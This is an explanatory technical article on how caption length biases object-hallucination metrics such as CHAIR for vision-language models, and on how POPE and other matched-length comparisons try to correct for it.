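# Length bias in hallucination metrics for generated captions, and comparisons at matched length

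## How hallucinated objects are counted, and how caption length enters the count

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and writes text. When asked to describe a photograph, it sometimes mentions objects that aren't there, which researchers call object hallucination. They usually measure this by having a model caption a few hundred photographs whose contents are already recorded, then counting the objects that don't belong. The result depends on how well the model recognises what is in a picture, but also on how much it writes, because each additional object it mentions may be wrong. A length-aligned comparison of hallucination scores holds caption length equal or adjusts for it.

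*Finding the Correct Visual Evidence Without Forgetting* (Xie, Hua and colleagues, May 2026) reports results for a range of models that described sets of 500 photographs in detail, with a limit of 512 tokens (word pieces) per caption. Of the captions from Qwen3.5-9B, 54.1% contained at least one hallucinated object, against 24.6% for the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The newer model's captions were also more than twice as long on average, at 326 against 144. The paper does not give the unit of length, which could be words or tokens. The newer model did better than the older one on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the image, answering 89.8% correctly against 83.3%.

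In both models, an encoder turns the image into a series of tokens, and a language model then generates the caption one token at a time, each based on the image, the prompt and the caption so far. It stops when it produces an end marker or reaches its token budget, the maximum number of tokens it may generate.

### The CHAIR procedure

*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), the measure used for the percentages above. CHAIR relies on MSCOCO, a large collection of photographs with human-written captions, in which annotators have outlined and labelled objects of 80 kinds. The procedure has four steps.

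1. Extract the object words. A program splits the caption into words and puts each in the singular. It keeps two-word names together, so that "hot dog" does not register as a dog. A few hand-written rules deal with phrases such as "baby elephant", which would otherwise count as a person, since "baby" is on the list of words for people.
2. Map the words to categories. A synonym list assigns "player" and "chef" to *person*, and "table" and "desk" to *dining table*. Words that are not on the list drop out.
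3. List what is really in the image. This list combines the annotators' labels with the object words in the human captions. Rohrbach and colleagues found that they needed both: annotators did not label coffee tables as dining tables, though people writing captions call them tables, and those same people leave out many objects that are plainly visible. With either source alone the measured hallucination rate came out higher, and wrongly so.
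4. Compare. A mention counts as hallucinated if its category is not on the image's list.

Two scores follow:

CHAIR_S = captions with at least one hallucinated object ÷ all captions

CHAIR_I = hallucinated object mentions ÷ all object mentions

The 2018 paper illustrates CHAIR_I and CHAIR_S with two captions of one photograph. One model wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench." The caption mentions a person, a phone and a bench, but there is no bench, so one of the three mentions is wrong (CHAIR_I of 0.33) and the caption counts as containing a hallucination (CHAIR_S of 1). Another model wrote that a woman is talking on a cell phone, and scored zero on both. Its caption is nearly the same as the first without the last clause. The second model may have recognized that there was no bench, or it may just have stopped sooner, and the scores don't distinguish between the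 two explanations.

Some details of the code that Rohrbach and colleagues released matter for long captions. The code counts every mention, including repeats, so a caption that refers to the same dog three times has three correct mentions. For CHAIR_I, it pools mentions over the whole test set before dividing, so a caption with twenty mentions has ten times the weight of a caption with two. In CHAIR_S, all captions have the same weight, and one wrong mention is enough to fail a caption of any length.

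A separate weakness of CHAIR is that it covers only a set list of MSCOCO objects and their synonyms. It does not count an invented lamp, for example, because the list has no word for a lamp. *ALOHa* (Petryk, Chan and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposed an open-vocabulary measure.

### Precision, recall and F1

CHAIR_I is one minus precision, where precision is the share of object mentions that are correct. Neither CHAIR score measures what a caption leaves out. Researchers use recall for that, also called coverage, which is the share of objects in the image that the caption mentions. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR ÷ (P + R).

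If a photograph has eight listed objects, a caption that names only two of them has a precision of 100%, a recall of 25% and an F1 of 40%. A fuller caption that names seven objects, six of them correctly, has a precision of 86%, a recall of 75% and an F1 of 80%. Only the fuller caption counts as hallucinated under CHAIR_S, which therefore ranks it below the first, even though its F1 is twice as high.

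F1 is the β = 1 case of F_β = (1 + β²)PR ÷ (β²P + R), and a β below 1 favours precision. *Tell Models Where to Deviate* (2026) sets β at 0.2 in one of its tests, on the ground that a faithful caption need not mention every object. With that setting, the cautious caption again ranks higher, scoring 90% to the fuller one's 85%. User preferences do not settle how to weight precision against recall either, since Rohrbach and colleagues cite research in which some visually impaired users preferred correctness and others coverage. Many papers now report some of these figures alongside CHAIR. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025), for example, gives precision, recall, F1 and average caption length.

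### From nine words to a paragraph

Rohrbach and colleagues built CHAIR for the captioning models of the time, which wrote one sentence averaging nine words, so the paper calls CHAIR_S a "per-sentence" score. Captions are no longer limited to one sentence, but *Exposing Hallucinations To Suppress Them* (2025) still defines CHAIR_S as a share of sentences. The original code scores each caption as a unit, however many sentences it has.

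On the main 2018 test set, CHAIR_S ranged from 7.4% to 17.7%. Rohrbach and colleagues found "no obvious correlation" between a model's average caption length and its hallucination rate. The captions were about nine words long, so there was probably little variation in length from which to detect one.

The usual test today asks a model to describe in detail each of 500 images from the 2014 MSCOCO validation set, which produces paragraph-length captions. Alvi, Shuvo and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, measured captions averaging 96 words for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a widely used open model, under a 512-token limit.

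This has raised the ratio of CHAIR_S to CHAIR_I. In the 2018 results, CHAIR_S was about 1.3 to 1.5 times CHAIR_I for every model, as expected when a caption mentions only an object or two. Xie and colleagues report a CHAIR_S for Qwen3.5-9B that is about five times its CHAIR_I (54.1 against 10.55). The formulas are the same as in 2018, but CHAIR_S now reflects the number of mentions far more than it did.

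### More chances to err

Suppose a caption has n object mentions and each is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that all n are right is (1 − p)^n, so the expected CHAIR_S is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The expected CHAIR_I is p at any caption length. With p at 5%, the expected CHAIR_S is 23% for five mentions and 54% for fifteen.

| Object mentions per caption | CHAIR_S if 5% of mentions are wrong | CHAIR_S if 10% of mentions are wrong |
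|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 5 | 23% | 41% |
| 15 | 54% | 79% |
| 45 | 90% | 99% |

A model that errs on 10% of its mentions and makes five per caption gets a CHAIR_S of 41%, while one that errs on 5% and makes fifteen gets 54% and ranks lower. The bottom row shows that when captions are very long, nearly all of them contain a hallucinated object, so CHAIR_S barely distinguishes a model from another that errs twice as often.

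Alvi and colleagues argue that a method can lower CHAIR_S by making the model describe less, since a caption that names few objects rarely names a wrong one. Their example is VTI, a mitigation method (a change to training or decoding meant to reduce hallucination) that shifts the model's internal states as it writes. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, VTI lowered CHAIR_S from 53 to 36, but captions shrank from 96 words to 78 and CHAIR_I did not improve, going from 15.3 to 15.6. Shorter captions may not explain the whole drop in CHAIR_S. If object mentions had fallen in proportion to words, the formula would predict a CHAIR_S of about 47. The rest of the drop could come from fewer object names per word, or from the same errors being concentrated in fewer captions.

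Xie and colleagues' method uses the first few tokens of a caption to work out which parts of the image matter. While tuning it, they found that using one token instead of ten improved both CHAIR_S (23.5 against 32.6) and CHAIR_I (7.65 against 9.42). They chose ten anyway because the captions became abnormally short with one token, which they interpreted as lost content.

Real captions violate the independence assumption, mostly in ways that make CHAIR_S lower than the formula predicts. Some images are harder than others. If half the images carry no risk and the other half a 10% risk per mention, CHAIR_I is still 5%, but fifteen mentions give a CHAIR_S of 40% instead of 54%. Hallucinations can also lead to further hallucinations; Rohrbach and colleagues saw a cat lead to a chair, and a dog to a frisbee. Repeated mentions matter too, since a second reference to a dog that is plainly in the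 image adds little risk of a new error. The formula gives the direction of the effect and its rough size, but it does not predict a particular model's score.

### A rising error rate per mention

CHAIR_I divides by the number of mentions, which corrects for the extra chances for error in a longer caption, but it still tends to rise with length because later mentions tend to be wrong more often. If, in the earlier caption with fifteen mentions, the first five are wrong 5% of the time and the last ten 15% of the time, the expected number of errors is 5 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.15 = 1.75, so CHAIR_I is 1.75 ÷ 15, or 11.7%. The probability of a clean caption is 0.95^5 × 0.85^10, about 15%, so CHAIR_S is 85%. A model that wrote the same first five mentions and then stopped would have a CHAIR_I of 5% and a CHAIR_S of 23%, even though it was no better at recognising objects.

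Several studies have found this rise. *Seeing is Believing* (2024) reports that the share of hallucinated sentences goes up towards the end of the description for all three models it studied. In *HaloProbe*, Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026) examined captions that LLaVA-1.5-7B generated for 5,000 MSCOCO images and found that correct objects cluster early and hallucinated ones late. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025) reports the same pattern, with position measured as a percentage of caption length. Even in the nine-word captions of 2018, the hallucinated object came at word six on average, but this is weak evidence by itself, because most nouns after the subject fall around there in such a short sentence.

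Evidence from comparing long captions with short ones is harder to interpret. In *Attention at Rest Stays at Rest* (2026), CHAIR_I rises with response length for every method compared, but it also rises with the number of objects in the scene. A crowded scene probably calls for a longer caption and is also harder to describe correctly, so some of the apparent effect of length may come from the content of the photographs. Comparing early and late mentions within the same captions avoids much of this problem.

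Repetition, by contrast, can lower CHAIR_I, because the metric includes every mention of an object. Zohrabi and colleagues found that captions usually mention a hallucinated object only once, while correct objects recur. If a caption mentions four correct objects and one wrong one once each, its CHAIR_I is 20%. If it mentions each correct object twice, the score falls to 11%, even though the caption still contains the same false object. CHAIR_I can therefore rise or fall as a caption grows, depending on whether the added text introduces new objects or repeats old ones.

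### Both effects in published scores

Alvi and colleagues also scored LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a successor to LLaVA-1.5, at three token budgets. They used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, so a caption generated under the smallest budget is the opening of the one generated under the largest.

| Token budget | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 11.0 | 4.60 |
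| 128 | 19.0 | 6.10 |
| 512 | 30.0 | 7.49 |

CHAIR_S nearly triples across the rows, although the model is the same in each. Solving CHAIR_S = 1 − (1 − p)^n for n roughly separates the effect of more chances for error from the effect of a higher error rate. The scores correspond to about 2.5 independent chances per caption at 64 tokens and about 4.6 at 512 tokens. The actual number of mentions is likely higher, because of repeats and clustered errors. If only the number of chances had grown, CHAIR_S would have risen from 11 to about 19. If only the error rate had grown, it would have risen to between 17 and 18. The two effects are therefore similar in size here, and each makes the other worse.

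Comparisons between different models are less clean. These are the unmodified models in the results of Xie and colleagues, in order of caption length:

| Model | Average length | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | POPE accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 82.7 | 48.6 | 13.52 | 84.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 87.4 | 20.8 | 7.58 | 89.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | 100.0 | 21.2 | 7.07 | 88.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 144.5 | 24.6 | 7.13 | 83.3 |
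| GLM-4.1V-9B | 145.7 | 26.2 | 6.36 | 89.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 158.1 | 29.2 | 7.91 | 88.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 316.6 | 51.6 | 9.84 | 89.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 326.5 | 54.1 | 10.55 | 89.8 |

Excluding LLaVA-1.5-7B, the oldest model, the CHAIR_S ranking of the other seven exactly matches their ranking by caption length. POPE accuracy does not follow this order. Seven models that differ in many other ways are weak evidence for a general rule, and studies that deliberately vary length measure the growth better. Still, anyone who read CHAIR_S as a ranking of visual ability would conclude that the Qwen models have been getting steadily worse.

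Models that write short captions can still have a high CHAIR_S. LLaVA-1.5-7B writes the shortest captions of the eight models, but nearly half of them contain a hallucinated object because 13.5% of its object mentions are wrong. Its CHAIR_S is close to that of Qwen3-VL-8B, whose captions are almost four times as long but have a lower error rate per mention. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar case among diffusion models, which generate text by filling in many positions over repeated passes. The model with the shortest captions, at 63.5 words, has the highest CHAIR_S of its group, 39.35%.

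Captions of equal length may still offer different numbers of chances to hallucinate an object, because the formula uses the number of object mentions, for which length is only a proxy. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and GLM-4.1V-9B write captions of almost the same length, yet GLM has the higher CHAIR_S and the lower CHAIR_I. One possible explanation is that GLM names more objects in the same space.

Scores for one model can also differ widely between papers. Zohrabi and colleagues report a CHAIR_S of 24.8 for Qwen3-VL with greedy decoding, less than half the 51.6 that Xie and colleagues found, though both groups used 500 MSCOCO images and the same prompt. The CHAIR_I figures are much closer, at 8.0 and 9.84. A smaller token budget would produce that pattern, and a different release of the model might too, but the cause is not established.

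The same rough calculation gives about 7 independent chances per caption for Qwen3.5-9B and 3.8 for the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B. With 7 chances and its error rate unchanged at 7.13% per mention, the older model would have a CHAIR_S of about 40 instead of 24.6. The extra chances therefore account for roughly half of the gap between its score and the newer model's 54.1. The other half comes from the newer model's higher error rate per mention, 10.55%. That rate could be higher because the model recognises objects less well, which the POPE result makes doubtful, or because so many of its mentions come late in a long caption. CHAIR_S and CHAIR_I for the finished captions do not show which explanation is right.

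## Whether length causes the errors: an experiment on context

Late mentions in a caption are wrong more often than early ones, but this doesn't show why. Length could be the direct cause, with small errors accumulating as the model writes, or the cause could be something that changes as a caption grows, such as how much of the image is left to describe. In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by changing the image or the prompt and recording where hallucinations appeared. They concluded that the risk comes from the model's growing reliance on context rather than from length itself, but their experiments support a narrower claim. Context here means everything the model conditions on: the image, the instructions and especially the text it has already written.

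### Where hallucinated objects appear

For each object in a response, Zheng and colleagues computed a relative position:

relative position = position of the object in the response ÷ length of the response

An object's position score is its token position divided by the caption's length, so an object at token 60 of a 100-token caption scores 0.6. In captions of 500 randomly chosen MSCOCO images, hallucinated objects tended to come later than real ones for all three models tested (LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen-VL-Chat and MiniGPT-4). Position alone distinguished the two with an AUC of about 0.71 for each model. The AUC (area under the ROC curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated object has a higher position score than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would give 0.5.

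The risk stops rising before the end of the caption. In LLaVA-1.5, the final stretch with 5% of the real objects has only 4.3% of the hallucinated ones, so the last few mentions are no riskier than average. In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*, Peng, Yang and colleagues saw a related dip in captions for 300 images. Real and hallucinated objects both became rarer in the last tenth of the caption, where the model tends to sum up the scene's atmosphere.

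The measure of relative position comes from Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*. In hand-annotated MiniGPT-4 descriptions of 200 images, they found that hallucinations were concentrated towards the end. They suggested that earlier hallucinations and growing uncertainty accumulate and lead the model to make further errors.

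However, Zhou and colleagues found the same late clustering in short captions from models such as OFA and BLIP-2, where very little can accumulate. Sentence structure may explain some of the clustering, as with the nine-word captions of 2018, but the result suggests that relative position partly reflects the order in which models mention things. A model may name the obvious objects first and the doubtful ones last, whatever the caption's length.

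### Cropped images and fuller prompts

Zheng and colleagues made two changes. In one, they cropped each image to a central square with about a third of the original area, then annotated the cropped image again. In the other, they added two sentences describing the image to the prompt and asked the model for other details. They used only 50 images in this experiment because someone had to annotate the crops by hand. Both changes moved hallucinations to earlier relative positions.

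They then compared prompts with zero, one or two descriptive sentences. With each added descriptive sentence, hallucinations appeared earlier on average. Every prompt had four sentences, with filler making up the difference, so the number of sentences in the prompt does not explain the shift. They propose that both changes leave the model with fewer real objects to mention, so it gets to the uncertain ones sooner.

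This is evidence against the idea that hallucinations appear only once a response has reached a certain length. But relative position also depends on the length of the response. A hallucination at token 60 scores 0.6 in a 100-token response and 0.4 in a 150-token one. A model with less to describe would probably write less, which would raise the scores, but the reported results give positions without the response lengths needed to check this.

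Hallucinations can also appear earlier on average without becoming more numerous. Suppose a 100-token caption has hallucinated objects at tokens 60, 80 and 90, for an average position of 0.77. If the caption for the cropped image has the same length but only one hallucinated object, at token 20, the average falls to 0.2 even though there are two fewer errors. Captions with no hallucinations aren't included in the average.

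The fuller prompt also removes correct mentions from the start of the response. For example, a model might correctly name a dog, a sofa and a table, then invent a chair. If the prompt already covers the dog and the sofa, the invented chair moves from fourth place to second, even though the model is no worse at recognising objects. Cropping has a similar effect, but it also cuts through objects at the edges, which may make them harder to recognise.

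The two changes therefore support the claim that where hallucinations appear depends on how much is left to describe as well as how much the model has written. They do not rule out an effect of length, or show that more context produces more errors.

### Coherence and completeness

Zheng and colleagues offer two hypotheses about how context leads to hallucination. According to the coherence hypothesis, a model needs to attend to the parts of the image it has already described to stay consistent with its earlier text, but it also needs to attend to new parts to avoid repeating itself. They propose that this conflict spreads the model's attention thinly, which causes hallucinations.

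To test this, they recorded the model's attention map over the image as it named each object, then measured the cosine similarity between the maps for pairs of objects in the same caption. Pairs of hallucinated objects had more similar maps than pairs of real ones. Attention tended to concentrate on the relevant region for real objects but was diffuse for hallucinated ones.

We would expect a diffuse map for any object that is not in the image, whatever led the model to name it, so the test is weak evidence for the proposed conflict. Hallucinated objects also tend to appear close together late in the caption, and their maps may be similar only because the words are near each other. A detection test partly addresses this second concern. The researchers replaced the end marker of a finished caption with "There is also", took the next object the model named as a reference, and flagged earlier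 objects with similar maps. This gave an AUC of 0.823 for LLaVA-1.5, compared with 0.707 for position. The gains were smaller for MiniGPT-4 (0.766 against 0.705) and Qwen-VL-Chat (0.762 against 0.711), but in each case similarity carried information that position did not.

The completeness hypothesis is that a model tries to produce a complete description and adds plausible objects when it runs out of ones it recognises. The evidence comes from the test with added sentences and from a second test that gave the model five different prompts for each image. On average, about 30% of the hallucinated objects appeared in only one of the five responses.

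That figure makes hallucinations look more repetitive than they are, because the formula counts an object once for every response it appears in, so an object in all five responses counts five times. If each distinct object counted once, the share of hallucinated objects appearing in only one response would be between 46% and 68%. Even so, the repetition is hard to reconcile with errors that build up at random, since different wording should then lead to different errors. The repetition fits the completeness hypothesis, but it also fits ordinary misrecognition, because a model that mistakes a shadow for a dog may well do so under any prompt.

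HalTrapper, the mitigation method in the same paper, gives clearer evidence about length. It collects objects that the model is likely to hallucinate, runs the model a second time with those words inserted after the image, and lowers the probability of words that score highly in the second run. On LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding, CHAIR_S fell from 52.2 to 41.6 and CHAIR_I from 14.6 to 11.9. Average caption length barely changed (100.8 to 100.0), and neither did recall (80.3% to 80.1%). The error rate can therefore fall without captions getting much shorter. This doesn't confirm either hypothesis, because suppressing the right words would reduce errors whatever caused them.

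### Different text at the same point in the caption

Peng and colleagues provide more direct evidence that context matters. They intervened at the second sentence of a caption, sampling five candidate sentences and using an object detector to choose one without hallucinated objects. The model then continued as usual, and its later sentences contained fewer hallucinated objects and more real ones than without the intervention. Intervening only at the third sentence had a similar effect.

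This comparison matches sentences by their place in the caption, which avoids the problem with relative position. Changing the earlier text changed the later errors, which we would not expect if length alone caused them. The chosen sentence may differ from the original in other ways, such as its topic, so removing the false object may not account for the whole effect.

Models can also often reject their own hallucinations when asked about them separately. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Robust Hyper-Detailed Image Captioning*, had people label the objects in detailed captions from LLaVA-NeXT, then asked the model whether each object was in the photo. The answers separated real from hallucinated objects with an AUC of 0.814, compared with 0.575 for the probability the model had assigned to the object's word while writing the caption. That probability failed completely for hallucinations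 after token 192.

Han, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch*, checked 100 such short questions per model by hand. When LLaVA-1.5-7B answered that an object from its own caption wasn't in the image, it was right 94% of the time. Many hallucinations therefore can't come from the model simply being unable to see that the object is missing. Something about writing a long caption contributes, although answering a yes-or-no question is also an easier task.

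Han and colleagues then trained models to prefer captions with fewer of these contradictions. They plotted hallucination against relative response length on AMBER, a benchmark of 1,004 images with fuller annotations than MSCOCO. Hallucination generally increased with length, but much more slowly after training. The trained LLaVA-NeXT had a lower hallucination rate at 80% of the maximum length than the original had at 40%. Its coverage of the objects in the images also fell, from 63.1% to 59.7%, so some of the improvement may come from naming fewer objects. Still, the relationship between length and error can differ even between models with the same architecture.

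### Attention to the image

Lee and colleagues suggest that a model relies more on its own text and less on the image as its output grows. They present this as a hypothesis and support it with earlier research and the test of separate questions, but *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites it as something they showed.

Other studies have measured the change directly. *Visual Attention Never Fades* (2025) reports that in 3,000 captions from LLaVA-1.5, the share of attention on the image fell as the captions grew. *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Adaptive Attention Calibration* (2025) found a similar decline in InstructBLIP, using a measure of how relevant the image was to each new token. *IKOD* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) examined eight models. Between the first and last twentieth of the response, the share of attention on the image fell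 by 26% in InstructBLIP and by 53% to 80% in the others.

Yang and colleagues explain the decline by the way models calculate attention. A model gives each earlier token a score, exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum, so that the shares add up to one. In simplified form:

share of attention on the image = A_image ÷ (A_image + A_text)

Here A_image and A_text are the sums of the exponentiated scores for image and text tokens. Each new text token adds a positive amount to A_text, while the number of image tokens stays the same. If A_image is 60 and A_text is 40, the image gets 60% of the attention. If A_text triples to 120, the image gets 33%. Under this mechanism length does matter, because every additional token takes some attention, whatever its content. The mechanism also makes the distinction between length and context less clear, because a longer caption always adds to the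 model's context.

The link between lower attention and particular errors is weaker. Yang and colleagues found that hallucinated objects came 4.8 to 21.8 percentage points later than real ones in the same caption, depending on the model, but average image attention dropped by only 0.1% to 9.7%. When Zheng and colleagues used the image's share of attention to detect hallucinations, the AUC was 0.449 for LLaVA-1.5, 0.573 for Qwen-VL-Chat and 0.643 for MiniGPT-4, and position did better for all three.

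IKOD offers some evidence that the decline contributes to errors. For each token, it makes a second prediction from a compressed version of the earlier text, which leaves more attention for the image, and combines this with the ordinary prediction. Yang and colleagues report fewer hallucinations in all eight models without a loss of object recall. Combining two predictions could help for other reasons, so the result doesn't isolate attention as the cause.

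### Length and question type in chest radiographs

A strong correlation between length and hallucination can also come from the mix of questions. In *HalluCXR*, Wang and Li (2026) asked six models three types of question about each of 856 chest radiographs: an open-ended request for findings, a request for a differential diagnosis (clinical reasoning), and a yes-or-no question about one finding. Across the 15,408 outputs, the rank correlation between length and hallucination was 0.44. Outputs with hallucinations averaged 1,297 characters, and those without averaged 402. Wang and Li count missed findings as hallucinations as well as invented ones, so their rates are not comparable with CHAIR.

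Length predicted hallucination better for some question types than for others. The AUC was 0.789 within clinical reasoning questions, 0.645 within open-ended requests, and 0.449 within targeted questions, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

| Model | Targeted: hallucinated (%) | Targeted: average characters | Clinical reasoning: hallucinated (%) | Clinical reasoning: average characters |
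|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 27.6 | 82 | 79.1 | 128 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.8 | 187 | 97.2 | 1,834 |
| GPT-5.1 | 29.8 | 339 | 96.5 | 2,752 |
| InternVL2 | 33.9 | 367 | 98.6 | 1,399 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 20.9 | 396 | 98.8 | 1,897 |
| Qwen2-VL | 65.0 | 207 | 98.8 | 1,499 |

Every model wrote more and erred more often on clinical reasoning than on targeted questions. Pooling the two tasks would produce a correlation between length and error rate even if length made no difference within either task. On targeted questions, LLaVA-NeXT wrote the longest answers but had nearly the lowest error rate, while Qwen2-VL wrote about half as much and erred three times as often.

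The high AUC for clinical reasoning is probably due largely to one model. BiomedCLIP selects findings from a list instead of generating text, so its outputs are always short. The rates in the table imply that it produced about two thirds of the clean outputs for clinical reasoning. If length had no relation to error within any model, this imbalance alone would give an AUC of roughly 0.77, close to the 0.789 that Wang and Li found. A similar calculation for open-ended requests gives about 0.56, well below the reported 0.645, so length may have some relation to error within models for those requests.

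### Length as a proxy

Tests based on short questions largely avoid this problem. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* points out that question-answering tests, unlike captioning tests, implicitly control for length. If context causes the errors in captions, length is a proxy for factors such as how much text the model has already written and how little of the scene remains to describe. Hallucination scores still need adjusting for length, because longer captions contain more late mentions, which are unreliable whatever the cause.

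Adjusting for length can't remove every difference in context, though. A hundred tokens may be enough to describe everything in a photograph of an empty beach but only a small part of a crowded kitchen, so models should be compared on the same images as well as at the same caption length. One correction is also unlikely to suit every model, since Han and colleagues show that training can change how fast errors increase with length.

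## Changing the prompt: the POPE study and captions of a requested length

Small changes to the wording of a prompt can change hallucination scores substantially. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, had five models caption MSCOCO images using two instructions with nearly the same meaning: "Generate a short caption of the image" and "Provide a brief description of the given image". They scored the captions with CHAIR.

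| Model | Short caption: average length | CHAIR_I | CHAIR_S | Brief description: average length | CHAIR_I | CHAIR_S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 35.8 | 14.8 | 25.4 | 98.5 | 30.2 | 76.8 |
| LLaVA | 64.3 | 10.5 | 32.7 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 62.7 |
| MultiModal-GPT | 11.6 | 11.1 | 15.0 | 45.7 | 18.2 | 36.2 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 24.7 | 6.7 | 9.5 | 116.2 | 9.2 | 31.5 |
| InstructBLIP | 8.5 | 2.6 | 3.7 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 3.4 |

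Four of the models wrote longer captions when asked for a description, and both of their scores got worse. InstructBLIP's captions were about the same length with either prompt, and its scores barely changed.

The models' ranking also changed. Li and colleagues point to LLaVA and MultiModal-GPT, which trade places on CHAIR_I, but only 0.6 points separate them each time. LLaVA and mPLUG-Owl show a larger reversal on CHAIR_S, where LLaVA is 7 points worse with the first instruction and 14 points better with the second. In both cases the model with the longer captions scores worse. On CHAIR_I, mPLUG-Owl is worse under both instructions.

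Length doesn't explain all of the change in CHAIR_I. MiniGPT-4's captions became nearly five times as long, but its CHAIR_I rose by only about a third, while LLaVA's captions grew by 41% and its CHAIR_I by 79%. Asking for a description may change what a model writes about as well as how much it writes.

### Yes-or-no questions in place of captions

In response, Li and colleagues stopped scoring captions and built POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), the yes-or-no benchmark mentioned earlier.

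1. Take 500 images from the MSCOCO validation set, each with more than three annotated objects.
2. For each image, choose three objects that are present.
3. Choose three objects that are absent. In the random version of the test, any absent object will do. The popular version uses the absent objects that are most common in the dataset as a whole. The adversarial version uses those that most often appear alongside the objects in the image.
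4. Ask "Is there a chair in the image?", or the equivalent for each object, and check whether the model answers yes or no.

The popular and adversarial versions are meant to be harder, because models tend to hallucinate familiar objects. For four of the models, Li and colleagues found that roughly half of the hallucinated objects in captions were among the ten most common in MSCOCO. InstructBLIP, the best of the five models, was 88.7% accurate on the random version, 81.4% on the popular one and 74.4% on the adversarial one.

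POPE has since grown to 27,000 questions, with images from two more datasets. *Mask What Matters* (2026) uses it with RePOPE, a set of MSCOCO labels that fixes wrong answers and drops ambiguous cases.

Response length doesn't affect a model's POPE score because the benchmark fixes the number of objects the model has to judge. Every model answers the same six questions about each image, and anything it adds after "yes" or "no" doesn't count.

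POPE also avoids CHAIR's word matching, which Li and colleagues considered another weakness of CHAIR. In *CLOSE* (2026), the standard CHAIR script counted 440 hallucinations in captions from a current model, Qwen3-VL-8B, but 80 of them were the word "orange" used for a colour and counted as the fruit. Another 44 were words that weren't used as nouns. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose captions were less than a third as long, these two errors accounted for only 7 of 431 counted hallucinations. Longer captions, or at least those that mention more colours, can therefore raise CHAIR scores without containing more false objects.

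Li and colleagues tried four caption prompts and four versions of the POPE question on LLaVA to test whether POPE is less sensitive to wording.

| Measure | Scores with the four wordings | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIR_I | 10.50, 18.80, 14.60, 11.60 | 13.88 | 3.22 |
| POPE F1 | 68.65, 66.83, 66.67, 67.58 | 67.43 | 0.78 |

The POPE study concluded that POPE is more stable across prompt wordings, but LLaVA was a poor model for this test because it answered yes to 95% to 99% of the questions in the main POPE results. Half of the objects asked about are present, so a model that always says yes has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 66.67%, whatever the wording. All four of LLaVA's F1 scores are within two points of 66.67%, so they may have been stable only because LLaVA said yes to nearly everything. InstructBLIP, which said yes to 55% to 69% of the questions,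 would have been more informative.

A model's tendency to say yes can distort its POPE scores, much as the length of its captions distorts its CHAIR scores. A model that always says yes has an F1 of 66.67%, and so does a very cautious model that says yes to only half of the objects present and to none of the absent ones. Their accuracy differs, at 50% for the model that always says yes and 75% for the cautious one.

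### Answers compared with free descriptions

POPE doesn't show which objects a model will mention when it describes a picture. *THRONE* (Kaul, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of models whose answers contradict their descriptions. LLaVA-1.5 described a man hanging clothes on a line behind a moving car and didn't mention a traffic light, but when asked, it wrongly answered that there was one. In another example, a model correctly answered that a photograph of bananas contained no apples or oranges, but included both in its detailed description.

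To measure the difference, Kaul and colleagues had eleven models describe 5,000 MSCOCO images in detail. Smaller language models then judged from each description which of the 80 MSCOCO object types were present. The resulting score combines precision and recall, with more weight on precision. Its rank correlation with POPE was only 0.2. The correlation rose to 0.4 when Kaul and colleagues extended POPE to cover all 80 types for every image. With eleven models, these figures are very uncertain. A measured correlation of 0.2 is compatible with anything from a moderate negative relationship to a strong positive one.

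Two versions of LLaVA show this more clearly. Between LLaVA-1.3 and LLaVA-1.5, F1 on POPE rose from 73.0% to 86.1%, but the share of correct objects in free descriptions fell from 80.5% to 68.1%. Longer descriptions can't explain the fall, since the median length also dropped slightly, from 532 characters to 509. The older model answered yes too often on POPE, with a precision of 58.0% and a recall of 98.4%. Much of the newer model's gain came from correcting this, which wouldn't necessarily improve its descriptions.

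The same results allow a rough comparison at matched length, and they show that models can hallucinate at very different rates even when they write about the same amount. Eight of the eleven models had median lengths between 473 and 555 characters, but the share of objects that were wrong ranged from 13% for LLaVA-Mistral to 45% for mPLUG-Owl.

Li and colleagues checked whether models' answers matched their captions. InstructBLIP's captions mentioned none of the 1,303 objects it classified as absent in its answers, and MiniGPT-4's mentioned 5 of 1,445. This is somewhat reassuring, but any one caption mentions few objects, so we would expect little overlap anyway. Lee, Han and their colleagues found that LLaVA models often contradict themselves when the captions are detailed. POPE removes the effect of length by not using long captions, so it also misses errors that arise only in them.

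In *Generating Accurate and Detailed Captions for High-Resolution Images* (2025), GPT-4o receives a finished caption and answers POPE's questions from the text. This keeps the number of questions fixed while still measuring what the captioning model wrote. But length affects the results again, because a longer caption mentions more objects and so leads to more yes answers, both right and wrong.

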